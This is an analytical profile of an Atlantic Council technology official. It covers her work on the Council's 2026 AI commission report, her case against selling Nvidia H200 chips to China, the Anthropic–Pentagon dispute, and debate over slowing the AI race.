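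Graham Brookie, a White House adviser under President Obama, is the Council's vice president for technology programs and strategy. According to his DFRLab biography, *Graham Brookie*, he oversees the same five programs and coordinates technology work across the rest of the Council. DeBlanc-Knowles presumably handles more of the daily management, but neither biography describes how they divide the job.

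### The Atlantic Council Commission

The Atlantic Council's Commission on Artificial Intelligence ran from October 2025 to June 2026. Unlike NSCAI, it had no mandate from Congress. Its report, *US leadership in the age of AI*, came out on June 1, according to a newsletter by Frederick Kempe, the Council's president. DeBlanc-Knowles edited it with Brookie and Raul Brens Jr., who directs the GeoTech Center. She co-wrote three of its ten chapters, on the overall findings, innovation and measurement.

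Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress were honorary co-chairs. Of the 19 commissioners, 13 worked for technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Three, including Kempe and Brookie, came from the Council. Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation was the only commissioner from another nonprofit, and none came from a university.

The Atlantic Council requires donors to accept its control over the content and conclusions of its work. This should stop a donor from rewriting a chapter, but it does little to limit the influence of commissioners, because the report presents its findings as the result of their joint deliberations. The Council also asks readers not to attribute the findings to any one commissioner or institution, so an outsider can't tell whether Nvidia's representative, for example, argued for or against a recommendation on chips.

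### Research money, adoption and allies

In the innovation chapter, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan wrote that federal spending on AI research had stayed at about $3.3 billion a year for four years. Most of the growth since 2020 must have come early. They called NSCAI's target of $32 billion a year "a worthy goal" but gave no new estimate of what the money would buy. If Congress doubled spending every year from $3.3 billion, spending would exceed the target in the fourth year.

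They were more specific about how to spend the money. They wanted rapid grants to respond to new developments, joint programs that put students on companies' AI projects, and large awards to leading scientists, modeled on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. They noted that the institute's program had led to more than 30 Nobel Prizes. Some of those winners would probably have succeeded anyway, since the institute picks already outstanding people.

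The commission also emphasized getting people to use AI. DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan cited Census figures that put adoption at 38 percent in the information sector, 13 percent in manufacturing and 8 percent in transportation. China was aiming for 70 percent across its economy by 2027. This compares a Chinese target with American results, and the two governments may count adoption differently. DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan proposed tax credits, cheap loans and conditions on existing grants to speed up adoption in fields such as health care and education.

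They also warned about the spread of Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Using data from OpenRouter, they put these models' share of global AI use at 30 percent in 2025, up from 1.2 percent at the end of 2024. OpenRouter is a single service that passes developers' requests to different models, so its data can show that Chinese models became much more popular among its customers, but it can't measure global use.

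In the findings chapter, deBlanc-Knowles and Brookie wrote that the breadth of the US coalition might matter as much as American capabilities at home. They expected rivals to help US partners build and govern AI if the United States didn't. Mark Scott and Pan, who wrote the chapter on allies, added that European governments feared Washington could use a "kill switch" to shut off their AI systems during a dispute. They recommended that the United States present itself as reliable rather than superior, which would be hard if partners doubted the supply would continue.

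### Safety testing and a national scorecard

DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan argued that progress depends on safety, because people and institutions won't adopt systems they distrust and a serious failure could set the industry back by years. They wanted the government to pay for better tests and benchmarks and to develop shared standards with other countries. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already carried out more than 40 evaluations of advanced models.

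These recommendations would improve testing, but they wouldn't require a company to test a model before releasing it. Coley Felt and Pan went further in the governance chapter, calling for a federal framework with some mandatory standards and rules on reporting incidents. Justifying safety mainly by its effect on trust is also risky, because people can trust a dangerous system or distrust a sound one, and a company that only wanted more users might find advertising cheaper than testing. The measurement chapter partly addresses this problem by making reliable, safe systems the foundation of trust.

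That chapter, which deBlanc-Knowles wrote with four colleagues, proposes a national AI scorecard. The authors saw three problems with existing measurements:

- Analysts spend too much time on how models score in tests and too little on how they work in people's hands.
- Agencies and universities collect useful data separately, with different definitions and timescales.
- Policymakers have no clear way to separate early warnings from results that show up later.

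A growing wait to connect data centers to the power grid is an early warning, while a public backlash comes later, when the problem is harder to fix. The scorecard would combine early and late indicators for public trust and the commission's six subjects: innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and allies.

Some of these indicators could conflict. One proposed measure is how quickly agencies buy and deploy AI, but an agency that tests a system carefully before using it will look slow. Even with a scorecard, someone would have to decide how much delay a better test is worth.

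### Her case against selling H200 chips to China

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but far better than the H20, which Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell that July.

DeBlanc-Knowles opposed the decision in the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. She signed this article alone, so it is better evidence of her own views than the commission's report. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

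1. The United States and China are in an "existential race" for AI supremacy.
2. China has caught up in most of what it needs. It has strong models, researchers and start-ups, plenty of data, and more than twice the electricity generation of the United States.
3. The clear US advantage is aggregate computing power, the total capacity of all the AI chips a country can use. In mid-2025 the United States had 74 percent of the world's total and China had 14 percent.
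4. Developers need that capacity to train new models, serve users and try out new designs.
5. Chinese companies could link enough H200s together to rival clusters of Blackwell chips, though at a higher cost.
6. China can't yet make enough chips of its own. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, or 1 to 2 percent of US production.

She concluded that the sales would give China the main thing it lacked. Chinese companies could use the chips to train better models and to compete with American providers by selling cloud computing abroad. She also doubted that limiting sales to approved companies would keep the chips from the Chinese military, and she worried that Nvidia would have fewer left for American companies and universities.

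The fifth step is the most important technically. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, if it can also supply the extra power and fast connections between them. China's large electricity supply, which she listed as a separate advantage, makes this easier and so strengthens her case.

How much the sales would erode the US lead is less certain, because it depends on how many chips Nvidia sells, and she gave no estimate. Total US capacity was more than five times China's, so a modest shipment could greatly help one Chinese developer while barely changing the national totals.

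Her second and third steps are also in some tension. If China could build models that rivaled the best American ones with 14 percent of the world's computing power, computing power may matter less than she suggested. Her best reply is probably that catching up takes less computing than getting ahead. In June 2026 she and Pan still judged US models the most capable, although they thought the gap was narrowing.

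### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales also want the United States to beat China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called US export controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. On this view, every H200 sold to a Chinese company takes a sale from Huawei, leaving it less money to improve its products. Chinese developers would also keep writing software for American hardware, making it harder to switch later. DeBlanc-Knowles included the main points of this case in her article, along with the government's share of the revenue.

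She answered that China would use Nvidia's chips until its own were good enough and then drop them. Her production figures suggest a stronger answer. If Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, it can probably sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Nvidia's sales would then add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. They would hurt Huawei more later, once it could produce more, but by then the Chinese government might be willing to cover the losses.

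China would also have to accept depending on American chips. After Trump allowed the H20 sales, China's internet regulator banned Chinese companies from buying the chips, citing security concerns. DeBlanc-Knowles thought the ban might have been meant to protect Chinese chipmakers or to hold out for something better. Either motive makes it doubtful that China would accept dependence for long.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such chip sales to China with a case-by-case review. The new rule required exporters to show that the sales wouldn't reduce supply to American customers, which formally addressed one of her objections. It didn't address her main objection, because chips can add to China's total without causing a shortage in the United States.

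### "Calibrated" controls

The commission's report is less strict on exports than deBlanc-Knowles's article. In the supply chain chapter, Sara Ann Brackett called export controls critical to the US lead in computing but wanted the government to calibrate them to hold back adversaries without undermining US companies or alienating allies. She wrote that the controls had slowed China's AI ambitions without crippling them. She described the H200 decision as the subject of substantial debate and took no side.

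Brackett's position is compatible with either banning or allowing H200 sales. A "calibrated" approach requires officials to weigh two harms, but the term doesn't specify how much of one they should accept to avoid the other. DeBlanc-Knowles had already weighed them and opposed the sales. In the energy chapter, Joseph Webster and Frank Willey came closer to her view, warning that chip exports to adversaries could raise prices for American companies and leave them less to spend on data centers and power.

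The commission meant its recommendations to give a direction rather than detailed instructions, and vague wording is common when 19 people have to agree. The softer wording therefore doesn't show that the commissioners from Nvidia and AMD, which both sell AI chips, influenced it. Nvidia's seat on the commission also didn't stop deBlanc-Knowles from publishing an article under her own name that opposed the company's interests. Other companies with seats had reason to like her position, since they compete with Chinese developers or need the chips themselves.

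### Anthropic, the Pentagon and public distrust

Her next signed article was about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI models for mass surveillance of US citizens or in autonomous weapons. Their contract talks broke down. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. Meanwhile, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon and said it contained the protections Anthropic had wanted.

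In the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), deBlanc-Knowles argued that the dispute reflected wider public distrust of AI. Many people didn't believe OpenAI, and removals of its ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent overnight. A poll later that month found that 57 percent of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. She also pointed to 20 data center projects, worth $98 billion, that local opposition had blocked in one quarter of 2025.

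She argued that officials and companies should treat this distrust as a warning, because if they dismissed it, AI could become a partisan issue and opposition could slow the country down at home and abroad. Her argument is partly strategic, so even someone who cares only about competing with China has a reason to listen to the public.

She called the administration's demand for "all lawful uses" a "maximalist" position that ran against public opinion. Her evidence was that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. That shows strong support for regulation in general, but not what people think about military contracts. Someone could want strict rules for AI companies and still believe the armed forces should decide how to use what they buy.

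Pentagon officials made roughly that argument. They said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, and that a supplier shouldn't dictate military decisions. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A commander also needs to know that a tool won't become unavailable during an operation because its maker objects.

The weakness in this case is that the word "lawful" can cover so much. US law allows agencies to buy some personal data from commercial brokers, and AI could combine those records into detailed profiles of millions of people. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban the weapons, and a future secretary could change it. New laws would be a better safeguard than one company's contract because they would bind every supplier and agency. Until Congress passes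 them, a contract may be the only way to set a limit. DeBlanc-Knowles called for rebuilding the "social contract" on AI but didn't say which terms the Pentagon should have accepted.

### Keeping the lead or ending the race

In both of her articles, she assumes that the United States should stay ahead in AI. She and Brookie make the best argument for this in their findings chapter. New models, they wrote, were becoming powerful tools for both attacking and defending computer systems. If American developers reached each new level first, companies and governments would have time to strengthen their defenses before an adversary had the same tools.

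Trey Herr, who leads one of the programs she oversees, was more skeptical about the race. In the July 2025 reactions to the AI Action Plan, he asked what the country was racing toward. He recalled the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War, which industry helped drive and which had less and less to do with national security. Herr argued that without a clear goal, it would be hard to know when the United States had won or whether winning was worth it.

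Other critics think the race itself is the main danger. A developer has less reason to delay a release for safety tests if it expects a rival to go ahead. And if the greatest risk is that people lose control of a powerful AI system, building it first offers no protection. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

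That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow down because AI's abilities were growing faster than the safeguards, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

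It is unclear where deBlanc-Knowles stands on the proposal. Her March article treated a "self-imposed slowdown" as a harm, but she was writing about one that public opposition might force on the United States alone. Her argument about cybersecurity could support a slowdown that also covered China, since that too would give defenders more time. Even her case for chip controls could be consistent with such a slowdown, because a country with a large lead can pause for testing without falling behind. But the controls might also convince Beijing that it has to race harder, and a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it.
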